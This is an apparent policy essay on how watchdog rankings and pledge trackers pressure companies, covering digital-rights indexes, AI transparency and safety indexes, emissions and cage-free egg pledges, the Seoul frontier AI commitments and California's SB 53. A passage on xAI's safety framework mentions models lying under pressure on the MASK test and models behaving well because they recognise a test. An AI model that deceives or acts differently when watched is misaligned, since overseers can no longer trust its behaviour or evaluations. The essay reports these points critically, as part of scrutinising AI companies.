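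How administrators treat protest is a separate problem. In September 2026, a few weeks after FIRE announced a record number of green lights, the American Civil Liberties Union and Amnesty International published a report on First Amendment rights on campus since the 2024 protests. *Who Is Right About Campus Speech?* (Custer, 2026) calls the report "damning".

A green light also doesn't guarantee a high place in FIRE's rankings. Texas A&M is the only Texas institution with one, but it ranks 192nd of 261 colleges in the 2027 edition, according to Texas Policy Research's *Texas Universities Earn F Rating on Free Speech*. The University of Texas at Austin, which has no green light, ranks 124th.

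## Repeating a ranking so that companies compete: digital rights and AI indexes

Watchdogs that rank technology companies can seldom call a company's practices unlawful, as FIRE can with a public university's rules, because most of the disclosures they want are voluntary. They therefore rely more on rivalry between companies.

A low score in a single ranking brings a company only brief bad press. If the watchdog repeats the same questions a year later, the company's staff know in advance what would earn a better score and can ask their managers for it. Rivals can also see whose scores have changed. This works only while the questions stay the same, because a company can improve and still lose points if the watchdog changes half of them. But a watchdog that never changes its questions will eventually be scoring companies on problems they have already solved.

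### The same 35 questions a year apart

Ranking Digital Rights covered 16 companies in its first index, in 2015. It revised its questions for the second, in March 2017, and expanded to 22 companies. For the third, in April 2018, it kept the same 22 companies and 35 indicators, so any difference in scores had to come from what the companies published or from how researchers read it.

The indicators fall under governance, freedom of expression and privacy. Each indicator consists of narrower questions about what a company tells the public, such as whether it explains how it responds to data breaches. Ranking Digital Rights (2025) gives 100 points for full disclosure on a question, 50 for partial disclosure and 0 if researchers find no disclosure.

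Between the 2017 and 2018 editions, 17 of the 22 companies made meaningful improvements, according to Gutermuth (2018), in *Scaling research and impacting change*. Several of them match particular indicators:

- **Data breaches.** Apple disclosed nothing about its response to breaches in 2017. A year later it was the only internet or mobile company that disclosed anything, and Vodafone had become the only company of any kind with full credit.
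- **Users' control over their own information.** Seven companies improved, including Google, Samsung and the Chinese company Tencent, though disclosure stayed low overall.
- **Content removed under a company's own rules.** No company published figures on this in 2015. Three had started to by the 2017 edition and four by 2018. Days before the 2018 index came out, and too late to count in it, YouTube published a detailed report of its own.

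Rebecca MacKinnon, the project's director at the time, told DW Akademie that many of the changes were "in direct response" to the previous year's evaluation. She had reason to want this to be true, but some companies agreed. In summer 2018 an independent evaluator interviewed 12 company representatives, and eight confirmed that their companies had made changes to fit the indicators better, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Our Impact*. People who agree to such an interview probably work for the companies that take the index most seriously, so the interviews show that the index influenced some companies, but not how many.

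MacKinnon also named a competing cause, the European Union's data protection law (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. She said that every platform with users around the world was changing its policies because of it. Many of the disclosures it required resembled the ones her researchers were looking for, so the improvements in users' control over their information are weak evidence that the ranking influenced companies. The figures on removed content are somewhat better evidence because the GDPR did not require them, but a German law had just begun to require large social networks to report on complaints about illegal posts.

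The best evidence comes from companies that followed the index closely or said they had used it. MTN, an African telecommunications company, cited Ranking Digital Rights in its first transparency report as a key source of the reporting standards it had followed. Telefónica carried out all three recommendations on its 2019 report card. Two Gulf telecommunications companies, Etisalat and Ooredoo, published privacy policies after the project had pointed out for years that they had none. This was a very basic step, but it gave customers a policy they could read and hold the companies to.

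There is less direct evidence that companies were competing with one another. Gutermuth points out that the South Korean internet company Kakao advertised its leading results on several indicators about user data in a blog post. Kakao evidently thought a high position was worth telling its customers about. Other companies may have been responding to their own preliminary results, which the researchers send them before publication. From these, staff can see which existing policies they could publish to gain points without having to beat another company.

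By the 2019 edition, 19 of the 22 companies had made positive changes. This kind of count includes a company whether it clarified a single sentence or published a new transparency report, and it leaves out anything the company did worse. MacKinnon said in 2018 that most companies would still get a failing grade by academic standards.

Other groups can use a ranking to make more specific demands. In October 2019 Access Now, an international digital rights group, wrote to all 24 companies then in the index and asked each to improve in one key area. Only 10 had replied publicly by the following March, according to Access Now's *Stepping up to the challenge*, which called the replies "just the first step". The other 14 apparently felt they could ignore a public letter based on their own results.

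### Stagnation and retreat by 2025

In 2020 Ranking Digital Rights added indicators on targeted advertising and algorithms because it had concluded that much of the harm came from companies' business models rather than from carelessness. The new indicators made the index more relevant but made its scores harder to compare with those of earlier years.

The April 2025 results for the largest platforms, the first in three years, were discouraging. Microsoft came top with 50 percent, the same score as in 2022, and for the third ranking in a row no company scored above 50 percent. Two companies had stopped publishing data on how they enforced their advertising rules. X, formerly Twitter, fell from first place to seventh, the largest drop the project had recorded.

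Ranking Digital Rights described the companies as stagnating and in some cases retreating, but also reported that most had improved a little and only two had lower overall scores. "Stagnation" fits the American companies best. The Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent made the most progress, mainly on governance. The project attributed their gains to President Xi Jinping's regulatory crackdown and pressure from international investors, not to its ranking. All three still disclosed nothing about government demands to remove content or hand over data.

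A company can lose its lead in a ranking when its owner stops caring about the contest, as happened with X. The project had last assessed the company just before Elon Musk bought it and took it private. Its disclosures on governance then declined most, and a private company has fewer shareholders to inform. When a leader falls, its rivals can also move up without improving. The project warned that American competitors were adopting some of X's practices.

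Ranking Digital Rights' *RDR embraces autonomy and community power* (2026) concludes that in some areas the largest companies will not close the most serious gaps "any time soon". The project plans quick investigations of companies that get less scrutiny, such as streaming, gaming and surveillance businesses, and will work with smaller platforms that want to do better. These companies may be easier to influence, but a one-off investigation can't show whether they improve.

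### Stars for a few simple practices

The Electronic Frontier Foundation asked far fewer questions in "Who Has Your Back". Its first edition, in 2011, offered companies four stars for telling users when a government wanted their data, being open about how often that happened, and defending users' privacy in court and in Congress. By 2013 there were six. A company earned each star by meeting a stated criterion, so its lawyers could easily see what was missing and customers could compare companies in seconds.

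In the spring of 2013, two of the 18 companies had all six stars: Twitter and Sonic.net, a small Californian internet provider. A year later, nine of 26 had all six, including Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft.

The scorecard listed what these companies should do, but it was probably not their main reason for doing it. In June 2013, between the two editions, Edward Snowden revealed how much user data American intelligence agencies were obtaining from technology companies. This gave the companies a strong commercial reason to show that they resisted government demands. The Foundation had also replaced the star for lobbying Congress with one for publicly opposing mass surveillance, which was an easy position for a technology company to take in 2014.

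So many companies had reached the top that the stars no longer distinguished between them or gave them anything to aim for. In 2015 the Foundation combined several of the older practices into a single star for "industry-accepted best practices" and tightened the rule on telling users about government requests. It also added stars for disclosing how long a company keeps data, for disclosing government requests to remove content, and for opposing "back doors" that would let governments get around encryption.

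Nine of 24 companies earned every star under the new rules, the same number as before, but Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter were no longer among them. The Foundation had raised its standard, so a customer who only counted stars might have wrongly thought that all four had become less protective. Raising the standard was reasonable, but publishing the old stars beside the new ones for a year would have helped.

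### The rise and fall of AI transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index applies the same idea to AI developers. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots, that can be used in many products. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities score each developer on 100 indicators, giving one point for every indicator on which it discloses enough. The indicators cover the data, labour and computing power used to build a model, the model itself, and how people use it.

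The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 41 in December 2025. The researchers collected the 2024 evidence in a different way, and in 2025 they changed both the indicators and the list of companies, so the rise and fall in the average may not reflect changes in how open companies were.

For the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports, which the researchers then published. Fourteen of the 19 companies they approached agreed. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024). Without the new information, the average would have been about 44.

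Some of these disclosures were substantial. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, revealed that it had trained its models on 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitting 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its first model card, a document describing a model and its limits, and its score rose by 50 points. Other companies disclosed much less. OpenAI gained one point, for clarifying that it had withdrawn an inaccurate tool for detecting AI-written text. Several companies gained points on data labour by stating that they had used no outside workers.

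Much of this is directly due to the index, because companies first disclosed many of the facts in reports they wrote for it. It is harder to show that being ranked in 2023 made companies more open in 2024. Bommasani and colleagues drew on an earlier study of face recognition, in which three companies narrowed the gaps in how well their systems worked across demographic groups after researchers publicly criticised them. Two systems that nobody had named still had large gaps. In the transparency index, however, the eight companies from the first edition scored only about one point more than the six newcomers.

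This suggests that being asked for a report mattered more than having been marked down before. The first edition may still have had an effect, since the newcomers could read the same published indicators and see how their rivals had scored. The newcomers also included more developers that let anyone download their models, and such developers tend to score better.

The table shows the six companies that appeared in all three editions.

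| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average | 36 | 54 | 43 |

All six companies' scores rose in 2024 and fell in 2025, but as a group they finished above where they had started. Only Meta and OpenAI finished lower, going from the two most open of the six in 2023 to the two least open by 2025.

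### Why the scores fell in 2025

The changed list of companies accounts for most of the drop in the overall average. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, including four that were not in the previous edition: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. These four averaged less than 22 points. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by 6 points, from about 55 to about 49, while the overall average fell by 17.

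The researchers had also made the indicators harder to satisfy. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the rest were altered, split or merged. In 2024 a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in terms as vague as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had deliberately trained the model to have. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore have lost points.

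Fewer companies took part, too. The researchers contacted 23 and received seven reports, half as many as the year before. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it did not regard itself as an AI developer. The researchers prepared reports themselves for six companies that had not submitted one, including Anthropic and Mistral, and these scored on average about half as much as the reports companies wrote themselves. Outsiders can't find what a company has never published, so part of that gap reflects how much companies cooperated. But these companies also scored somewhat lower on six indicators that anyone could check, such as whether a company had released its code. They averaged 3.5 points on these, compared with 4.6 for the companies that wrote their own reports.

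Some of the decline was still real. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. OpenAI had earlier named Microsoft as its computing provider, but no longer named one. Meta gave the type of chips it had used but not the number, and published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Anyone could download Mistral's previous flagship model, but not its new one. These cases are better evidence of a retreat than the averages, because they show how the same company's answers to similar questions changed.

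Wan and colleagues suggest that commercial competition made companies more secretive as AI changed from a research field into a business. Google said figures on computing power, combined with other details, could reveal its methods to competitors. Anthropic said it left 27 indicators unanswered to protect its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Copyright lawsuits also give developers a reason not to describe their training data. A company will usually accept a low ranking if the alternative is helping a competitor or a plaintiff.

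The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues think large companies want to avoid a very low position but gain little from a very high one. If they are right, a ranking could lead the lowest-ranked companies to improve without making companies compete much for the top positions.

The three highest scorers, IBM (95 points), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), sell mainly to businesses. Business customers have practical reasons to ask where training data came from and what the risks are, and IBM advertises its models as trustworthy. In 2024 some developers told the researchers they took part because customers wanted to know how transparent their products were. Amazon, which Wan and colleagues also class as selling mainly to businesses, scored only 39, so having such customers does not guarantee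 a high score. Even so, a watchdog that wants companies to compete should probably publicise its results among corporate buyers as well as journalists.

The 2025 edition produced some improvements even though the average fell. The researchers sent each company its draft scores. Companies' replies, along with a few corrections for consistency, raised the scores by almost 10 points on average. By the end, eight of the 13 companies had disclosed how they protect their model weights from theft, the subject on which companies had done worst in the study of the White House commitments. Wan and colleagues say their index led some companies to make these disclosures, which is plausible because the researchers had asked for them directly. But the index and the White House study used different criteria and sets of companies, so comparing their results overstates the change.

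### What changed between the AI Safety Index's editions

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its index, in late 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. Meta rose from an F in the first edition to a D+ in the latest, and Anthropic from a C to a C+. Three of the practices the Institute grades have changed over that period, and the case for crediting the index differs for each.

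**Answering the survey.** The Institute can take credit for every answer, since nobody would have filled in its questionnaire otherwise. Cumming describes the participation of five leading companies in December 2025 as a first, but the number had not risen by July 2026. A poor grade does not reliably get a company to respond, since Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek both received one in December and still did not answer the next survey.

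In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute identified OpenAI as the only company that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and urged others to do the same. OpenAI had published it in October 2024, before the first edition of the Institute's index, so the index cannot explain that decision. The publication followed press reports that OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it. By July 2026 the Institute considered the quality of Meta's policy reasonable, but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The Institute was still asking Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai to establish a policy and publicise it.

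According to the latest edition of the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller safety frameworks. The Institute's reviewers had graded companies on these documents since the first edition, and its recommendations gave staff a list of possible improvements. But the Institute notes that the companies made these changes as American and European legal deadlines approached.

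Evidence of the law's influence is clearer in one change at Google DeepMind, the addition of manipulation to the company's framework, which the Institute lists as progress. Wan and colleagues observe that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Google had signed, names the same risk. The index may have given people inside the company another argument for the change, but the code is the more likely cause.

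The companies without frameworks are also evidence against a strong effect. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, agreed at Seoul in 2024 to publish a framework. It has appeared in all four editions of the index, but the Institute was still asking it for a framework in July 2026. Mistral made the same promise and has no full framework either, but it first appeared in the latest edition, so it is too early to tell whether a bad grade will prompt it to publish one.

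Changes in overall grades are even harder to interpret than changes in particular practices. The index covered six companies at first and nine by 2026. Its panel also changed. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, graded companies for the first edition but not the latest. Since reviewers choose their own weights, a new panel can produce different grades from the same evidence. Scores can also fall because of events rather than policies. Grades for current harms dropped considerably in December 2025, partly because of what Cumming calls "horrific incidents" involving ChatGPT.

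A company's rank also depends on how other companies do. Meta rose two places in the latest edition, one of them because xAI fell behind it.

Both AI indexes could change some of their questions and still show trends over time. They could keep perhaps 20 core indicators unchanged for several years and publish a separate average for companies that appear in consecutive editions. When they change the other indicators, they could also score the previous year's evidence under the new rules. The Future of Life Institute could ask its current reviewers to regrade a few companies from an earlier edition. If they gave Anthropic's 2024 evidence a C+ instead of the original C, the company's apparent improvement would have come from the change in reviewers.

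## Following a dated pledge to its deadline

A watchdog following a dated pledge has to work to the pledge's deadline, which is often years after the announcement. When the pledge is made, the watchdog saves the exact wording, the deadline and the names of the signatories, and decides what will count as keeping it. Before the deadline, it asks each institution about its progress and publishes the answers while there is still time to catch up. On the deadline, it publishes a result for every institution, including those that have not replied. Afterwards, it keeps asking those institutions for a reply and leaves withdrawn pledges on its list.

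### Emissions targets for 2020

In 2017 the airline Finnair pledged to lower the intensity of its carbon emissions by about 17 percent from the 2013 level by 2020. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), when 2020 arrived, Finnair's financial statements did not mention the target, and the company had replaced it with two new ones, for 2025 and 2045.

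Many other companies did something similar. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, examined 1,041 firms with emissions targets that ended in 2020. The targets came from CDP, which runs the largest collection of corporate climate disclosures, and each ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 percent of either a firm's direct emissions or the emissions from the energy it bought. The firms' direct emissions in 2020 were about 5 percent of the world's total.

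| Outcome | Firms | Share | Firms that issued a press release about it | Firms whose outcome the press covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Missed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Vanished | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

A target counted as vanished if the firm had reported it to CDP in an earlier year, had not reported reaching it, and then stopped mentioning it while still answering CDP's survey. The survey asked whether a firm had a target that was active in the reporting year, so a firm that had dropped one target could answer truthfully by describing a newer one. A tracker can prevent this omission by asking each firm about the old target.

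Not every vanished target was missed, since some firms seem to have replaced theirs with more ambitious ones. But for targets that set an absolute cut in emissions, Jiang and colleagues could work out the result from the firms' own figures, and 63.2 percent of these firms would have missed. If the same share applied to all 320, about 28 percent of the whole sample would have missed, rather than 8.5 percent. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, because only 15 percent happened in 2020.

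The press covered three failures, by FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, and all three companies had already admitted them in their sustainability reports. The researchers found reports for 78 of the 88 firms that failed to meet their pledges, and only 26 acknowledged the failure. A firm that said nothing was therefore less likely to get bad press than one that admitted its failure.

Investors did not react much either. Share prices did not move significantly in the three days around the news, and shareholders did not file noticeably more environmental proposals. Agencies that rate companies' environmental records generally did not change their scores. Yet those scores and the tone of press coverage had improved when the firms first announced their targets, so a firm could benefit from setting a target and face almost no penalty for missing it.

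FedEx and Kraft Heinz may be exceptions. Their failures made headlines, their shares did 4 to 6 percent worse than expected over the following days, and both received environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two companies are too few to show that the headlines caused these effects, but a tracker could generate many more headlines like these by simply publishing the list of missed pledges.

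The study does not test whether a tracker would have led more firms to meet their targets. Firms that got more press coverage about emissions met their targets more often, but firms that expect to succeed may seek more coverage. Firms were more likely to drop targets quietly in countries that require environmental disclosure. Jiang and colleagues suggest that firms there were under more pressure to succeed, so quietly dropping a target did them less harm than admitting failure. If that is right, a watchdog that criticises only admitted failures will encourage firms to drop targets quietly.

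### Cage-free eggs

Animal welfare groups follow companies' promises about eggs much more closely. Besides EggTrack, there is ChickenWatch, a public database of pledges run by the Open Wing Alliance. The Alliance, which says it is a coalition of 84 animal protection organisations (Open Wing Alliance, 2026), also publishes an annual report on how many pledges companies have fulfilled.

Many egg pledges were due in 2025. A year earlier, Compassion in World Farming (2024) reported that 25 British companies had met their commitments or were making progress and 15 were at risk of missing the deadline. Those 15 still had a year to find suppliers.

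The latest global edition of EggTrack covers 852 commitments by 602 businesses. According to Footprint's *Egg challenge not quite cracked*, companies had on average moved 85 percent of their eggs to cage-free sources, up from 75 percent in 2023, but had fulfilled only 48 percent of the 415 commitments due in 2025. The average can be higher than the fulfillment rate because a company that buys 95 percent cage-free eggs raises the average but still misses its target. British Baker reports that 168 businesses were fully cage-free across all categories of egg.

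The Open Wing Alliance's figure, which Sarfas gives in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, is far higher. It covers pledges due in 2024 or earlier, from 1,147 companies according to Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*. The two trackers could both be right, because the Alliance's figure leaves out pledges due in 2025 and includes companies that finished years late. It also measures how many companies fulfilled their pledges rather than how many hens benefited, so a small café chain counts as much as a supermarket.

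A tracker also has to decide how to count withdrawn pledges. Suppose 100 companies make a pledge, 70 keep it, 20 miss it and 10 withdraw. The fulfilment rate is 70 percent if the tracker counts all 100 companies and 78 percent if it excludes the 10 that withdrew. Excluding them would mean that companies improve the result by abandoning their pledges.

EggTrack reports these cases separately. Companies had postponed the deadlines of 61 commitments and published new timelines for only 21 of them. Another 29 businesses had kept the pledge but removed its date, and 50 had withdrawn entirely, including Spar and Prezzo in the UK and Ireland.

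The egg pledges due in 2025 had a lower fulfillment rate, at 48 percent, than the emissions targets, 61 percent of which firms reported meeting. The comparison is rough because the companies and the difficulty of the task were different, but it doesn't support the idea that tracking alone makes companies keep their pledges. Tracking does make it possible to find out which companies postponed or withdrew. For the emissions targets, researchers had to reconstruct this years later.

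### Pressure on laggards, and trust in their figures

Campaigners usually approach a company privately before criticising it. If it still makes no progress or stops reporting, they name it publicly, and may follow with petitions, protests and advertisements aimed at its customers. Wicked Leeks' *Cracking progress on cage-free eggs while others fall fowl of commitments* describes how the Open Wing Alliance singled out Radisson Hotels, which had promised in 2019 to go cage-free worldwide by 2025. Radisson was reporting little progress and had removed its deadline. Campaigners also give favourable publicity to companies that fulfil their pledges. When Lagardère Travel Retail, which runs shops in airports and stations, reported reaching its target, the Alliance celebrated in a press release.

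Campaigners also keep checking after the deadline. The Humane League (2026) reviewed American food manufacturers, many of whose deadlines had passed, and found that most had followed through, but some had removed their policies and others had stopped reporting.

Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Compassion in World Farming encourages them to report their progress every year, but a company can choose what to include. Sodexo's British and Irish business, for example, had reached 99 percent for shell eggs but only 59 percent for egg products, such as liquid and dried egg. Shoppers in Britain and the European Union can check shell eggs, because a code on each one shows how the farmer kept the hen, but they cannot check the egg in a jar of mayonnaise.

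Even a claim of "100 percent cage-free" can be misleading. Lagardère reported that 62 percent of its egg supply in Asia was physically cage-free and that it used credits for the rest. A company that buys a credit pays for cage-free production elsewhere, while the eggs it serves may still come from caged hens. Credits can help cage-free farmers where supply is short, but a tracker should publish both numbers, because most readers would take "100 percent" to mean that the company had stopped buying eggs from caged hens.

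Missing reports distort averages too. EggTrack's British average of 97 percent covers only the commitments on which companies report, so a company that is far behind can raise the average by ceasing to report. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded cage-free campaigns, instead assumes in its comparison of retailers that a company that publishes nothing has zero cage-free sales, which probably understates progress.

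Open Philanthropy also found a check that does not depend on food companies. At the poultry industry's largest trade show, one of its staff asked manufacturers of hen housing about their sales, and almost all said they had stopped selling new cages in North America and Europe. This is good evidence that farms were changing, but it does not show that any particular company had kept its pledge. Nor does it show that the pledges caused the change, since some American states ban the sale of eggs from caged hens.

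### Why a net-zero target is harder to follow

An egg pledge concerns one ingredient and one farming practice. The company controls what it buys, and a single percentage shows its progress. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* reviews the egg campaigns alongside the more complicated Better Chicken Commitment, which sets standards for the breed, living space and slaughter of chickens raised for meat. A company can meet one of these standards and miss another.

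To assess a net-zero target, a tracker first has to establish what the company is counting. The company may count only its own emissions or also those of its suppliers and customers, and it may use offsets, which are payments for cuts made elsewhere. Its total emissions can fall because it has cleaned up a factory or because it has sold one. The NewClimate Institute, a climate research group, points out that figures for suppliers' and customers' emissions may not be comparable from year to year because a company's business changes.

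The deadline is also often 2050, when few of the executives who set the target will still be in their jobs. A tracker can partly deal with this by following promises that are more concrete and due sooner. The Institute proposes supplementing the overall emissions target with targets for specific transitions. For example, a delivery company could promise that 80 percent of its vans will be electric by 2030. Anyone with its fleet records could check that without estimating its customers' emissions.

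### The frameworks promised at Seoul

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a promise, part of which was as simple as an egg pledge. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks "by the upcoming AI Summit in France". That summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, so the watchdog could record, yes or no, whether each company had published something by that day.

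Assessing the rest of the promise required judgement. Each company was to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, explain how it had chosen them, and describe how it would keep risks below them. It also had to set out what it would do if a model reached a threshold, and commit not to develop or deploy a model if it could not reduce the risk enough. A footnote required that it be possible to assess whether a model had breached a threshold. Companies could change their approach if they publicly explained why. The text did not appoint anyone to check compliance.

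Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the pledge on 7 February 2025, just before the deadline (MLex, 2025). A tracker needs to record when each company signed, because it would have been unfair to treat these four as nine months behind three days after they joined.

The Midas Project (2025) graded the original 16 companies and announced the results on 19 February, nine days after the deadline. Anthropic had the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten of the 16, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the promise. The group also found the thresholds vague and incomplete at all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft. Ten therefore looks like an undercount, because a vague threshold hardly meets the requirement that people be able to assess whether a model has breached it.

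The ten failures were not all alike. METR's list of published frameworks shows that ten of the original signatories had published one by March 2025, though xAI's was only a draft. IBM and Samsung had published documents that METR did not count as full frameworks. Four signatories had published nothing, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names them as Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. If the Midas Project judged the same documents, four of its ten failures were companies that had published a framework with something missing. A letter grade does not separate these companies from those without a full framework, though adding a missing section is easier than writing a framework from nothing.

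Little happened after the deadline. In December 2025 METR still listed the same four original signatories, along with MiniMax and 01.AI, as having published no framework, even though the low grades and the list had been public for months. The egg campaigners can threaten a hotel chain with protests, but a research body like Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute has few customers whom an American nonprofit could reach.

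### xAI's late framework

xAI published something by the Seoul deadline, but xAI (2025) described it as a "first draft iteration" that would apply to "future models not currently in development". It therefore covered none of the models that xAI was already selling or building. Most of the thresholds were placeholders. For example, xAI gave the maximum rate of lying on the honesty test MASK as "X%", and suggested 50 percent as a possible value.

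The company also set itself a new deadline, promising an updated version "within three months". The file is dated 10 February 2025, so the update was due by 10 May. A second copy, from xAI, is dated 20 February and repeats the promise, which might have given the company until 20 May. A tracker should use the earlier date, because reposting a promise does not extend its deadline.

xAI missed both dates. The Midas Project drew attention to this in May, but it had no quick effect. In July xAI released its new flagship model, Grok 4, without a safety report, as Fortune (2025) reported. The finished framework from xAI has the date 20 August, which is 102 days after the company's own deadline and more than six months after the one set at Seoul.

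| | Draft of February 2025 | Framework of August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Future models not yet in development | xAI's models, such as Grok |
| Limits on dangerous knowledge and skills | Placeholders for six named tests | None for these tests |
| Limit on answering restricted biology and chemistry questions | None | Fewer than 1 in 20, on xAI's internal test |
| Limit on lying in the MASK test | Placeholder, with 50% as an example | Less than 50% |
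| If xAI learns of an imminent catastrophe | It "would immediately notify" the relevant law enforcement agencies | It "may notify" them if it decides this is warranted |

The August version was better than the draft in some respects, since it applied to existing models and contained two definite limits. But outsiders could not rerun its internal test of biology and chemistry questions, whereas several of the draft's tests were public. xAI had also changed "would" to "may" in several statements about its response to an emergency, including one about shutting a system down. A watchdog that recorded only that the final version had arrived would have missed these changes.

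In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch objects mainly to the use of MASK as the safeguard against losing control of a model. The test puts a model under pressure to mislead someone and compares its answer with what it says when asked neutrally. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. Stein-Perlman argues that the test measures how readily a model will lie to please whoever instructs it, which has little to do with whether it is secretly pursuing its own goals. A model with such goals could also behave well because it recognised the test. Even if MASK were relevant, he thinks a limit of 50 percent would be far too high.

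xAI had acknowledged part of this problem. Its framework noted that models may behave differently if they recognise a test, and it promised further thresholds, though without a date. That is a reason to treat the August limits as a first attempt, but not to treat them as evidence that the models were safe. When Stein-Perlman reposted his criticism on AI Lab Watch a week later, xAI had not replied.

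By then xAI had also released the coding model that exceeded the limit on MASK. xAI defended the release, but Stein-Perlman pointed out that the framework contained no exception for coding. The Information reported the breach about a month later and noted that the press had not covered it before. According to Gallagher, a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just under the limit.

A tracker could have marked xAI separately on four points: whether the document was on time, whether it contained everything promised, whether xAI followed its rules, and whether those rules were any good. In February 2025 the mark for timeliness would have been "draft only". In August it would have been "late", and the mark for completeness would have improved because xAI had set some limits. The mark for compliance would have changed a week later, when xAI released the coding model. The mark for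 quality depends on expert judgement, and a reader who disagreed with Stein-Perlman about MASK could reject it without disputing the dates.

A watchdog also needs to update these marks when the company replaces the document. xAI updated its framework on 30 December 2025, two days before a California law requiring such documents took effect, and said the new version complied with the law. Another version took effect on 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026).

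## Linking the score to law, money and staff

The Midas Project could record that xAI's safety framework was late, but it could not make xAI act. A watchdog in that position needs help from someone with more power, such as an attorney general who can sue, an investor who can withhold money, a customer who can buy elsewhere, or employees who can speak up or leave.

### How a voluntary promise becomes binding

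A public promise is usually not a contract, because nobody gave the company anything in return for it. It becomes one if the company signs an agreement with someone who can enforce it. OpenAI did this in October 2025, when it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to its restructuring. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), OpenAI agreed in return to use its charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritise safety, and stay in California.

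A promise can also create liability under consumer protection law, which forbids businesses to make misleading statements to the public. A company that advertises a safeguard it doesn't have may be liable even if it never signed anything. The statement has to make a factual claim, such as "we monitor every test", which a court can compare with the company's records. "We take safety seriously" is too vague to be false. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, partly under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (University of Auckland, 2026) reports that the complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's own page about parental controls.

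Finally, a statute can require a company to follow whatever plan it has published.

| Legal basis | Who can enforce it | What they have to show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The other party to the agreement | The company broke a term | OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California |
| Consumer protection law | Usually a state or federal agency, sometimes consumers | The company's statements were misleading | Florida's 2026 suit against OpenAI |
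| Statute on published plans | The official named in the statute | The company did not follow its own plan | California's SB 53 |

A watchdog can supply evidence for any of these cases but usually cannot bring one itself. Private citizens sometimes try. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff in Hawaii asks for a pause on OpenAI's products there until the company adopts safety measures it has called necessary, including its "previous commitment to allocate 20 percent of resources" to alignment and safety research. OpenAI's pledge covered only computing power. Its lawyers would surely point out the difference, so anyone planning to sue over a promise needs a saved copy of its exact wording.

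### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* describes it as the first American law to regulate the developers of the most advanced models. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, the largest developers must publish a safety framework setting out how they will prevent catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. They must follow that framework and may not make misleading statements about whether they have.

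Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A watchdog that finds a breach therefore has to persuade that one official to act. The watchdog can at least put the company on notice, as FIRE did with its letters to college administrators.

The law leaves most of the content of a framework to the company. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that it "basically" requires a developer to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it, and not violate it. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, considers this flexibility arguably a strength because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, accepts that legislators should not write technical standards but objects that companies will write weak ones. Her main example is Anthropic,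 which published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law shortly before it took effect. That document defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the company's more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary.

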